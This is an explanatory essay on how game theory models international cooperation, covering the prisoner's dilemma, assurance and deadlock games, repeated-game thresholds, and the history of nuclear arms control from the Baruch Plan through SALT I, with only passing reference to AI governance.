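# Nuclear, Ozone and Climate Cooperation as Games, and What Carries Over to AI

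## The games used to model cooperation between states

International cooperation means governments adjusting their policies to get something that each wants but none can get alone, such as an end to an arms race, an intact ozone layer or a stable climate. No authority above states can make them keep a promise, a condition that political scientists call anarchy. Governments still reach agreements, with widely different results. They ended nearly all production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, but had much less success limiting greenhouse gas emissions under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The United States and the Soviet Union capped some kinds of nuclear weapon by treaty but kept building others. Researchers now ask whether states could also agree to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence, and which of these earlier cases AI most resembles.

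Much of the writing on these cases relies on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its best-known model, the prisoner's dilemma, dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American military research organisation, had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). By the 1980s, political scientists were using such games to model whole fields of policy. They proposed that trade, arms control and the environment might each have a different strategic structure, which would affect both how likely cooperation is and what obstacles it faces, as Fearon explains in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998).

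### Two states and four outcomes

Suppose two states each choose between restraint (say, not deploying a new missile) and defection (deploying it). Each state controls only its own choice, but its result depends on both. There are four possible outcomes, and game theorists label a state's payoff from each one with a letter.

| | The other state restrains | The other state defects |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
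| This state defects | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

A payoff ordering is a state's ranking of these four results, and it determines which game the state is playing. An equilibrium is an outcome that no player can improve on by changing only its own choice. Three orderings matter most for arms, ozone, climate and AI. All three rank T above P and P above S, and they differ only in where they place R, the value of mutual restraint.

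| Game | Payoff ordering | Example (T, R, P, S) | Equilibria in a single play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | R > T > P > S | 3, 4, 2, 1 | Both restrain, or both defect |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 4, 3, 2, 1 | Both defect |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 4, 2, 3, 1 | Both defect |

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Whatever the other does, each serves less time by confessing, yet both would serve less time if both kept silent than if both confessed. In the table, a state whose rival holds back gets 4 by defecting and 3 by holding back. If its rival defects, it gets 2 by defecting and 1 by holding back. So both defect and get 2, when both could have had 3. Reassurance does not help, because a state would defect even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. The two sides need enforcement, meaning some arrangement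 that makes a state lose more by defecting than it gains.

The assurance game, or stag hunt, comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), applied the hunters' ranking of outcomes to arms races. From best to worst, the outcomes for a state are: mutual disarmament, being armed while others are disarmed, an arms race, and being disarmed while others are armed. No player wants to cheat a partner who cooperates. A hunter leaves his post only because he suspects that another will, perhaps because the other misunderstands the situation or distrusts a third hunter. Voicing this suspicion gives everyone more reason to leave. Inspections or visible first steps can give the players some of the confidence in one another that they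 lack.

Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) uses the term "deadlock" for any game in which at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual restraint, such as one between superpowers that both prefer arms racing to arms control. Better inspections or stricter penalties do not help in such cases, because the states do not want the restraint these measures would protect. A deal becomes possible only if the payoffs change or a government comes to see them differently. Oye cites the American negotiators in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, who tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side can gain from a nuclear war when each can destroy the other after being attacked.

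A fourth game, chicken (T > R > S > P), is named after a contest in which two drivers race toward each other. Mutual defection, where neither swerves, is the worst result for both, so each tries to make the other swerve.

### Repetition and confidence

States rarely interact only once. If two states face the same prisoner's dilemma year after year, each can punish the other's defection in later years, and that threat may be enough to keep both restrained. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes the simplest strategy of this kind, the grim strategy, in which a state starts with restraint, continues as long as neither has defected, and defects forever once either has.

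Let δ be the weight that a state puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It is 0 for a government that ignores the future and close to 1 for one that cares about next year almost as much as this year. If both sides follow the grim strategy, a state that keeps restraining collects R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A state that defects collects T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint pays at least as well as defection when

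δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5. At that weight, cooperating and defecting are both worth 6. A larger payoff for defecting alone raises the threshold. If T is 10 and the other payoffs are unchanged, the threshold is 7/8, or about 0.88.

The idea is nearly as old as the game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash described the grim strategy in comments on a draft of Flood's RAND report, and he saw that δ can reflect either impatience or the chance that the game will continue. A leader in a final term may therefore have a low δ even if the country's interests run for decades.

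The condition holds only under demanding assumptions. If both sides know which round is the last, each will defect in it, which removes the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the start. Oye thinks this matters little in practice because governments seldom know when their dealings will end. He gives more weight to the requirement that payoffs stay roughly the same from round to round. Annual military budgets nearly meet this requirement, but a surprise attack does not because it changes what the victim can do afterwards.

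States must also be able to detect defection. Oye warns that the threat of reprisal weakens when they cannot. If a defector can cheat for k rounds before the other side reacts, it collects T in each, and the condition for cooperation becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, increasing k from 1 to 2 raises the minimum δ from 0.5 to about 0.71.

Fearon raises a different objection, that the formula covers only the enforcement of an agreement, and states must first settle its terms. There are usually many possible treaties that all sides would prefer to none, but the sides rank them differently. Fearon argues that putting more weight on the future makes cheating on a treaty less attractive, but it may also delay the signing, because each government has more reason to hold out for better terms if it cares about living with them for a long time.

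Repetition does not guarantee restraint either. The chapter *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that defection in every round remains an equilibrium however much the states value the future. Two states that could sustain restraint may still fail to begin it because neither expects the other to. For this reason, Jervis analyses the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in much the same terms as the stag hunt. In both games, the question becomes how confident a state must be that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself.

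In a single assurance game the answer follows from comparing averages. Let p be the probability, in the state's own estimate, that the other side will restrain. Restraint then brings pR + (1 − p)S on average, and defection brings pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is at least as good when

p ≥ (P − S)/[(P − S) + (R − T)].

With R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If S falls to −4, so that restraining alone is disastrous, the threshold rises to 6/(6 + 1), or about 0.86. The order of the payoffs is the same, and mutual restraint is still the best outcome for both states, but each now needs to be about 86 percent sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself.

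Oye wrote that, in theory, only the order of the payoffs matters in games played once, not the distances between them. That is correct for the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is better against either move, but wrong for an assurance game with an uncertain partner, as the jump from 0.5 to 0.86 shows. The arithmetic better fits Jervis's view that fear of being exploited, a low S in these terms, drives insecurity between states more strongly than anything else. A hunter who will starve without food today chases the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does.

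American officials disagreed about S when they debated a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates believed catastrophe would be almost certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. Two people who rank the four outcomes the same way can give opposite advice if they disagree about how bad the worst one is.

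### Many countries and a public good

Protecting the ozone layer and the climate involves nearly every country, and the benefit is a public good, which every country receives whether or not it contributes. In a simple model of this problem, each of N countries can act at a cost of c to itself, and each country that acts gives every country, itself included, a benefit of b. Whatever the others do, acting changes a country's own payoff by b − c. If every country acts, each gets Nb − c.

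Free riding, which means benefiting from the good without helping to provide it, arises when Nb > c > b. Take ten countries with b = 1 and c = 4. If all ten act, each gains 6. A country that drops out while the other nine act gains 9. A country that acts alone loses 3, and if nobody acts, everybody gets 0. In the notation of the two-state game, T = 9, R = 6, P = 0 and S = −3, which is the ordering of the prisoner's dilemma. The same incentive to drop out exists in smaller groups. If only five countries act, they gain 1 each and the other five gain 5 each. Any member that left the group would raise its own payoff from 1 to 4.

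The game depends on c, the cost of acting. At a cost of 0.8, each country gains by acting even if no other does, so no treaty is necessary. Oye calls this harmony. At a cost of 12, all ten countries would lose 2 each by acting together, and they are in deadlock. The free-rider problem arises when the cost is between 1 and 10. An estimate of the cost of restraint therefore often implies which game countries are playing.

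The model assumes that each additional country's action adds the same benefit, which is often false. If extra contributions matter less as the good accumulates, the temptation to free ride grows as more countries join in. If the good arrives only once enough countries contribute, the game can become more like an assurance game, in which a country wants to act if most others do. Treaty designers can sometimes cause this change deliberately by creating a tipping point above which every country still outside is better off joining. In *The Possibility of Cooperation*, Taylor says he wrote an earlier book partly to question the common belief that public-good problems are always prisoner's dilemmas. That belief is still common, but whether a problem is a prisoner's dilemma has to be checked case by case.

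### Where the payoffs come from

The calculations so far take the payoffs as given, but governments do not publish their payoffs. Fearon observes that assigning preferences is so difficult and contested that most of the work in such a theory is arguing about what they are.

The main risk in using these games is circular reasoning. An analyst sees two states building weapons, concludes that each prefers to build no matter what the other does, and calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. The analyst then cites the prisoner's dilemma to explain why they build. The weapons-building can't count as evidence for this explanation, because the analyst used it to infer the payoffs. The same behaviour could equally come from deadlock, or from an assurance game in which neither state trusts the other.

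Teaching material also blurs these possibilities. A 2023 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare presents the Cold War arms race and climate mitigation as prisoner's dilemmas, and says the superpowers kept building weapons because neither could be sure that the other was not doing the same. That explanation describes an assurance game rather than a single prisoner's dilemma, in which a state defects even against a rival it trusts completely.

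Wagner, in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983), argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts to which scholars apply them. Oye drew a practical rule from Wagner's warning. An analyst who sees conflict should first suspect deadlock, in which the parties have no common interest in cooperating, before asking why they failed to cooperate. If the parties do cooperate, the analyst should first suspect harmony, in which neither is tempted to defect, before asking how they resisted the temptation.

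Lehtinen, in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (2011), argues that it is conceptually impossible to define a player's payoffs in a game as whatever its choices reveal. Some economists use this definition, which would seem to justify inferring payoffs from behaviour. One difficulty is that a state's choice reflects its beliefs about the other side as much as its preferences, so in the assurance game a state may defect even if it wants mutual restraint more than anything else. Negotiating positions can also mislead, because a government willing to accept limits may reject them at first in the hope of better terms.

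Jervis found independent evidence in a British army memorandum of March 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, a region on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson compared three outcomes and recommended building. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off than before. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. This ranking is T > P > S, and Nicholson wrote it down before the decision, for his own government's use.

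Jervis noticed that the memorandum never considers the case in which neither side builds, and he thought this strongly biased the analysis. The omission also makes the game impossible to classify from the memorandum alone, because only R, the payoff when neither side builds, separates the three games. Nicholson's remark about money spent for no gain implies that Britain would have been at least as well off if neither built, which counts against deadlock. Nothing he wrote shows whether Britain would have preferred that outcome to building alone, so the railway may have been a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Other evidence about preferences includes private minutes, estimates of what restraint would cost, and surveys in which politicians rate each outcome, such as those the psychologist Scott Plous ran during the Cold War.

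A fair test of any classification, whether of missiles, ozone, climate or AI, must establish what payoff ordering its author claimed, what evidence other than the behaviour being explained supported that ordering, what the game predicted, and what happened. The games predict different responses when one state offers mutual restraint on terms that both sides can fully verify. In an assurance game, the other state accepts and has no wish to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, it accepts if it expects retaliation for cheating, and it will cheat if it can do so undetected. In deadlock, it refuses. A first refusal may only be a bargaining move, so a refusal that continues as the terms improve is better evidence of deadlock.

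## Was the nuclear arms race a prisoner's dilemma?

Scholars who applied game theory to the Soviet-American arms race usually assumed it was a prisoner's dilemma. Critics of this model accepted that both sides kept building but offered different explanations. Some thought each side armed out of fear and would have stopped if it could have trusted the other. Others thought at least one government preferred the race to any treaty it could get.

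### How the game became the standard model

The earliest formal models of arms races did not include choice. In 1919 the British scientist Lewis Richardson wrote a pair of equations in which each state's arms respond automatically to the other's. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) describes how analysts after the Second World War turned to the prisoner's dilemma, and then to its repeated version, in which lasting restraint represents an arms control agreement. *Explaining the Long Peace* (Zagare 2017) reports that military analysts had adopted game theory for tactical problems with few objections. Applying it to larger questions of war and peace met more resistance, including from two leading game theorists, Oskar Morgenstern and Anatol Rapoport.

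The economist Thomas Schelling, who published *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960, helped make the prisoner's dilemma the usual model of the nuclear arms race. Amadae (2015) points out in *Prisoners of Reason* that Schelling started by assuming that both superpowers wanted peaceful coexistence rather than dominance, which suggests an assurance game. He settled on the prisoner's dilemma because the stakes were so high and neither side could be certain what the other intended. His solution was for each side to protect enough weapons to retaliate after a first strike.

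Amadae objects that this model represents states that only want security as states that would most like to exploit each other. Doubt about a rival lowers p, the estimated chance that it will restrain, but does not raise T, the payoff from arming alone, above R, the payoff from mutual restraint. Schelling's shortcut is less of a problem if the aim is only to predict behaviour. When disarming alone could be fatal, a state in an assurance game also arms unless it is nearly certain of its rival's restraint, so the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma often predict the same choice. They still call for different policies, because reassurance can help only in the assurance game.

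By the 1980s analysts were applying the model to specific weapons. Kirby's *SDI and the Prisoner's Dilemma* used it to discuss the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence research program that President Reagan announced in March 1983. The psychologist Morton Deutsch applied it to the American decision to build the hydrogen bomb. American leaders expected the Soviet Union to exploit the bomb if it built one first, and Deutsch thinks they were probably right. He says both sides feared falling behind and were tempted to get ahead. Only the temptation distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game. A state in an assurance game also fears falling behind, because it would rather race than disarm alone. The plentiful evidence that both sides were afraid therefore doesn't show which game they were playing.

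### The security dilemma

Jervis explained how states can end up in an arms race even when none of them wants an advantage. In what he called the security dilemma, many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that large could also seize German trade and colonies. British officials correctly regarded Germany's new fleet as an offensive weapon, but often overlooked the threat their own navy posed to Germany.

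Governments that do not understand this problem make it worse. A government that believes its own arms are obviously defensive will take a rival's objection to them as a sign of hostile plans. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. He was treating any objection as evidence of guilt, although a frightened Soviet government would have objected to NATO just as an aggressive one would. By the mid-1970s American opinion had shifted somewhat. Jervis cites a survey in which 36 percent of military officers considered Soviet motives primarily defensive.

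If the superpowers were in an assurance game, each could gain by making the other feel safer. Some American analysts argued around 1960 that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. This advice makes sense if Soviet leaders were arming out of fear, because protecting their missiles raises S, their payoff when they hold back and the other side does not. Jervis also saw the danger of assuming that a rival is merely afraid. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and their efforts to reassure him helped bring about disaster.

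### Plous and the perceptual dilemma

Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, tried to measure how each superpower valued the possible combinations of arming and disarming, and how it thought the other side valued them, instead of inferring these preferences from the weapons they built. He surveyed the United States Senate and people who stood in for Soviet political elites, and supplemented the surveys with both governments' political declarations.

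Plous concluded that both countries preferred mutual nuclear disarmament to every other outcome, but that each believed the other would most like to arm while its rival disarmed. He called this a perceptual dilemma. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players know each other's payoffs, because each side knows its own preferences but misjudges its rival's, so neither knows which game they are playing.

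Suppose both governments have the assurance-game payoffs used earlier (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 1), under which a government does better by showing restraint only if the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If each puts that chance at only 10 percent, both arm, and each sees the other arm as it expected.

Jervis had already described how governments with such payoffs misread one another. Plous traced the distrust to a mistake about what the other side wants. Two hunters can know that they both want the stag and still worry that one of them will panic, but in a perceptual dilemma, each hunter wrongly thinks that the other prefers rabbit. Inspections can show what a rival is doing now, but a government that is wrong about what its rival wants will suspect that any restraint is temporary.

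A second article, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987), reported an experiment on how to escape such dilemmas. Some subjects faced a prisoner's dilemma and others a perceptual dilemma. Plous compared two strategies for playing against them. Status Quo was a matching strategy, while Disarmament Initiatives began with unconditional cooperation before switching to matching. Status Quo kept behaviour, attitudes and emotions competitive in both games. Disarmament Initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

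One would expect that difference from the payoffs. If both sides begin by arming, a player who only matches the other's moves will keep arming, and the other side will never see evidence against its suspicions. Unconditional cooperation provides some, though in a prisoner's dilemma it also gives the other side a chance to take advantage. But the experimenter chose the games, so the results concern how people behave in a perceptual dilemma and are not evidence that the superpowers were in one.

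Disarmament initiatives can work even in a prisoner's dilemma, so a successful one would not prove that misperception had caused the race. In *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma* (Betz, 1991), 40 men and 40 women played a game with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, described as an arms race, against a simulated opponent. The opponent followed either tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, or GRIT, which takes small conciliatory steps and invites the other side to reciprocate. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, especially when the opponent also communicated.

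An Australian study later put Plous's question to federal parliamentarians, a chamber of commerce, and army and peace groups. These respondents more often saw the Soviet-American relationship as a prisoner's dilemma than as a perceptual dilemma, and many saw both countries as aggressive. This is limited evidence against Plous because the Australians were judging both superpowers from outside, much as each superpower judged the other. If outsiders tend to overestimate a country's aggressiveness, the Australians may have done so for both. But they may also have been right, since they had less reason than American or Soviet officials to make either country look peaceful.

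### Stated preferences and secret documents

The main weakness in Plous's evidence is that anyone can claim to favour disarmament, whatever they intend. Baliga and Sjöström, in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, analyse a game in which some players are very inclined to arm and others would arm only if almost certain that the opponent will. Both kinds mainly want to make the opponent less likely to arm, so both have a reason to sound conciliatory, and a professed wish for disarmament does not show which kind a player is. Talk can still carry information in this model, because players of a third, intermediate kind want to do whatever the opponent does, and they care most about finding out what that will be.

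The Soviet declarations are also difficult to interpret. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, notes that Soviet supporters of arms control often had to assure critics at home that the country was strong enough to negotiate. Some Western analysts took this confidence at face value, even though the nuclear balance heavily favoured the United States at the time.

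A survey of senators may also miss the people who run weapons policy. The Committee on the Present Danger had led the opposition to President Carter's arms control efforts, and Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts 32 of its members in the Reagan administration by November 1981. One of them, the assistant secretary of defense Richard Perle, rejected the idea that the superpowers could settle their differences by treaty and make the world safer by complying, telling the press, "I don't agree with any of that." For officials like Perle, the game was closer to deadlock than to a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the Senate preferred.

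Officials' internal papers are better evidence than surveys or speeches. Evangelista studied the disarmament talks of the mid-1950s using declassified American documents, including records of National Security Council meetings and memoranda from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the secretary of defense. By May 1955 the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty, yet the talks failed. Evangelista concluded from the documents that the United States did not want an agreement at that time, so the game was deadlock. The government did not release the defense secretary's memorandum in full until July 1989, four years after Plous published his survey.

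The 1955 talks count against Plous's explanation as well as the prisoner's dilemma. Evangelista doubts explanations based on individual leaders' mental barriers because they leave out the domestic groups that wanted to keep arming. He similarly criticizes tit-for-tat for treating each state as a single player. But a deadlock in 1955 doesn't establish what the two governments wanted in 1963 or 1987.

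Evidence about Soviet preferences is thinner. Evangelista draws on a transcript of Nikita Khrushchev's taped reminiscences and on the memoir of Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected. People who write memoirs know how events turned out and have reputations to protect. Actions that require a sacrifice are more convincing, such as the second series of force reductions that Moscow announced in May 1956.

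Soviet military planning, however, favoured more arms. According to the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, Soviet planners had to prepare for anything a conceivable opponent could do, however unlikely an attack was. A government that plans this way acts as if p were zero. It will arm even if mutual restraint is its first choice, and a rival will see the same weapons it would see if the government wanted superiority.

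### What Richardson's equations leave open

Records of arms spending might seem a more objective guide to the game than surveys or memoirs. In Richardson's model, a state with x arms facing a rival with y arms changes its own stock at the rate

ky − ax + g,

where k is how strongly it reacts to the rival's arms, a is its resistance to the burden of its own, and g is a grievance or ambition that leads it to build even against an unarmed rival. The rival has a matching equation. An analyst can fit such equations to military budgets, but they describe how fast states build and not how they rank the outcomes.

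Lichbach (1990), in *When Is an Arms Rivalry a Prisoner's Dilemma?*, connected the two kinds of model. He gave states utility functions, which assign a value to each combination of arms levels, of the type that Richardson's model implies, and worked out which restrictions on them produce a prisoner's dilemma, chicken, deadlock or a stag hunt. He examined a general version and two specific formulations. One of the specific formulations is compatible with the equilibrium outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock but not with those of chicken. Neither can yield the equilibrium outcome of the stag hunt, so an analyst who adopts either one rules out Jervis's explanation before looking at any evidence.

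Much depends on how one writes the utility function and which arms levels count as restraint. Suppose a state can hold either 0 or 1 unit of arms and values each outcome at

U = gx + kxy − ax²/2 − hy,

where h is the harm that the rival's arms do to it. The gain from a little more x is then g + ky − ax, which is Richardson's rate. The four payoffs are R = 0, T = g − a/2, S = −h and P = g + k − a/2 − h. With a = 2 and k = 1.5, changing only g and h produces three different games.

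| g | h | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | −2 | −3 | Assurance game |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1.6 | Deadlock |

A larger grievance turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because the state now gains by arming against an unarmed rival. The prisoner's dilemma and deadlock differ only in h, which does not appear in Richardson's equation. A state in a prisoner's dilemma and a state in deadlock would therefore react to their rivals in the same way, though the first would welcome a treaty and the second would refuse it. In this example, even perfect data on military budgets could not distinguish the two states.

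Fearon objects more broadly to both traditions. States in Richardson's model make no choices, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves out that weapons accumulate and that states can attack with them. In his own model, two equal states decide in each period whether to build a unit of arms and then whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender. If the states are patient enough and value conquest enough relative to the cost of building, both build until neither could win by secretly adding one more unit. They stop at the smallest whole number greater than 1/(m − 1). That is 1 unit each when an attacker needs 3 times the defender's arms, 3 units when it needs 1.5 times, and 11 when it needs 1.1 times. As m approaches 1, the stopping point grows without limit.

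In this model, an arms race can stop without a treaty, at a level of arms well above zero. A state that stops there may neither trust its rival nor be trustworthy itself. Better monitoring lowers that level because it shortens the head start a state could gain by building in secret.

### Unilateral cuts, tacit bargaining and treaties

A state can also learn what a rival wants by offering some restraint and seeing how the rival responds. In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) studied how well unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation reduce arms races between states with different preferences. They excluded chicken, in which a state would rather give way than see both sides defect, because they did not think it realistically modeled a race that continues for years. An arms race requires only that each side prefer a mutual race (P) to disarming alone (S).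 Half of the 24 strict rankings of the four outcomes meet this condition, and the two rivals need not share the same ranking.

How a state can try to end the race depends on which game it is in. In an assurance game, it may succeed by cutting its arsenal first. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side has to make its restraint depend on the other's, either by treaty or by a tacit understanding. In deadlock, a state can only try to change the unwilling side's payoffs, for instance by making that side's weapons less useful or easing its fears.

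Attempts to change a rival's payoffs can backfire. Downs and colleagues consider a defence that makes each of the rival's weapons 10 percent less effective. The rival needs more weapons to achieve the same military effect, but that effect also costs more. It builds more weapons than before if its demand is not very sensitive to cost, and fewer if it is. Missile defence could therefore speed up an arms race or slow it down.

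Uncertainty complicates every strategy. Downs and colleagues list its sources as deliberate misrepresentation, poor intelligence, difficulty interpreting the other side's actions, and a government's imperfect control over its own forces. In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke (1987) looked more closely at bargaining through actions rather than words. They quote a proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin that the United States build 400 small single-warhead missiles, put half its existing forces temporarily out of use, and invite the Soviet Union to do the same within six weeks. If Moscow agreed, the arrangement would become permanent.

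Downs and Rocke's simulation includes rivals that respond to such gestures in different ways. Suppose two states have each been adding 10 missiles a year and one cuts its increase to 4. The next year, a fully reciprocal rival also adds 4, a cautious reciprocator goes halfway and adds 7, and a rival in deadlock adds another 10. The response should show which kind of rival the state faces, but if the state's intelligence service overcounts by 3, it will see 10 new missiles and mistake a cautious reciprocator for a rival in deadlock. Downs and Rocke assumed some bias and found that a larger bias makes tacit bargaining almost impossible.

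Americans still disagree about whether their country's restraint led other countries to show restraint. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2021), an American research organisation that favours nuclear modernisation, rejects the idea that rivals will stop building weapons if the United States does. It thinks this idea has survived since the early 1960s because few people know the history of Soviet-American interaction.

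### What each game predicted about arms control

These accounts of the arms race led to different expectations about what treaties could achieve.

| Game | What the superpowers wanted | What arms control should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each most wanted to arm while the other held back | Limits last where each side can detect cheating and retaliate; cheating occurs where detection is poor |
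| Assurance game | Each most wanted mutual restraint but feared being caught out | Agreements follow better inspection or safer weapons, and both sides comply even when they could cheat |
| Perceptual dilemma | Each most wanted mutual restraint but thought the other wanted to arm alone | Unilateral initiatives draw a response, and cuts deepen as each side revises its view of the other |
| Deadlock | At least one side preferred the race to mutual limits | Talks fail even when verification is good, or governments limit only weapons they do not much want |

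A signed treaty is, on its own, weak evidence about whether the arms race was a prisoner's dilemma. It might mean that two governments overcame a strong temptation to cheat, or that they gave up something neither wanted. Better evidence comes from which weapons the treaty left out, whether military spending moved to them, and whether either side cheated when it had a good chance of escaping notice. The answers may differ between weapons, and even within one government. Evangelista notes that the United States Navy resisted the intrusive inspections needed to tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones, while other parts of the government were negotiating limits on nuclear arms.

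## What nuclear arms control limited and what it left alone

### An offer to give up the bomb

The first negotiations over nuclear weapons began when only the United States had them. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, recommended an international authority to control the facilities and materials for making atomic weapons worldwide. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the idea to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on possessing, producing and using nuclear weapons, with enforcement to be discussed only after the ban took effect. At the end of December, ten members of the UN's atomic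 commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked the plan from going further.

Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the United States would keep its bombs until international controls were working. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. A government in an assurance game could have refused either offer, because each required it to disarm alone for a time.

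Soviet documents point more towards deadlock. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's personal files, describes a scientific adviser warning in October 1946 that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. In November Stalin approved adding a call for inspection bodies, while the bomb program continued. A Soviet diplomat had privately told one of Baruch's aides that October that his country wanted to pursue its policies without outside control. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. The diplomat's remark is better evidence than Gromyko's recollection, and it fits what the Soviet Union was doing.

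*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports another reading, that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw it as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. If so, Soviet leaders could have rejected Baruch's terms and still been willing to accept equal ones. Deadlock is still the best description of 1946, but no one made an equal offer that would have tested it.

### The test ban of 1963

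The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Public alarm about fallout had made such tests politically damaging for governments. The treaty allowed underground tests, partly because the three countries could not agree on the inspections a complete ban would need. The two superpowers kept developing new warheads through underground testing for more than 25 years.

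Before the 1963 test ban treaty, the superpowers had observed an informal moratorium for almost three years. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 while the United States was still observing it, as one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma. After 1963 neither went back to atmospheric testing, although France continued until 1974 and China until 1980. Other countries can detect an atmospheric explosion from far away, so neither superpower could have cheated unnoticed. They also had less to gain from cheating, since they could test most weapons underground. For atmospheric tests alone, the game had probably become an assurance game.

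### Missile defences and multiple warheads

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited systems for shooting down incoming missiles, and an interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

Limiting missile defences can reduce danger. If one side could block most of a retaliatory attack, the other would have reason to build more missiles, or to fire first in a crisis. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side two defended sites, later reduced to one. Both sides could still research more exotic defences, but not test them, and either could withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake.

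Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) uses American records to show that officials supported the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for opposite reasons. Secretary of State William Rogers and the chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, thought missile defences were dangerous whoever owned them. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird thought American electronics would give the country a lead, and he wanted to build 12 sites. In August 1969 the first phase of his program survived in the Senate only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. Laird concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest, and he began to favour strict limits that would hold the Soviet Union to the level Congress would fund. When senators later seemed willing to pay for more, his department sought a limit of four American sites to one Soviet site. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger eventually settled for equal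 numbers.

Smith and Rogers ranked the outcomes as in an assurance game, preferring mutual restraint to arming alone. Laird ranked them as in a prisoner's dilemma, preferring to arm alone, but Congress had made that impossible. His realistic options were a treaty or a Soviet Union that built defences while the United States did not. Treating the United States as a single player with one payoff ordering would hide the disagreement that produced the treaty.

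The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that it survived even though the Soviet Union violated it by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. Satellites could easily spot a building of that size, whereas the prisoner's dilemma would lead us to expect hidden cheating.

The launcher freeze achieved much less. It let the United States keep 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Negotiators counted launchers because satellites could detect them, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. From 1970 the United States had been fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. It put three warheads on each of 550 missiles, raising its land-based total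 from 1,054 warheads to 2,154 without adding launchers. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and eventually put up to ten warheads on each of its 308 largest missiles.

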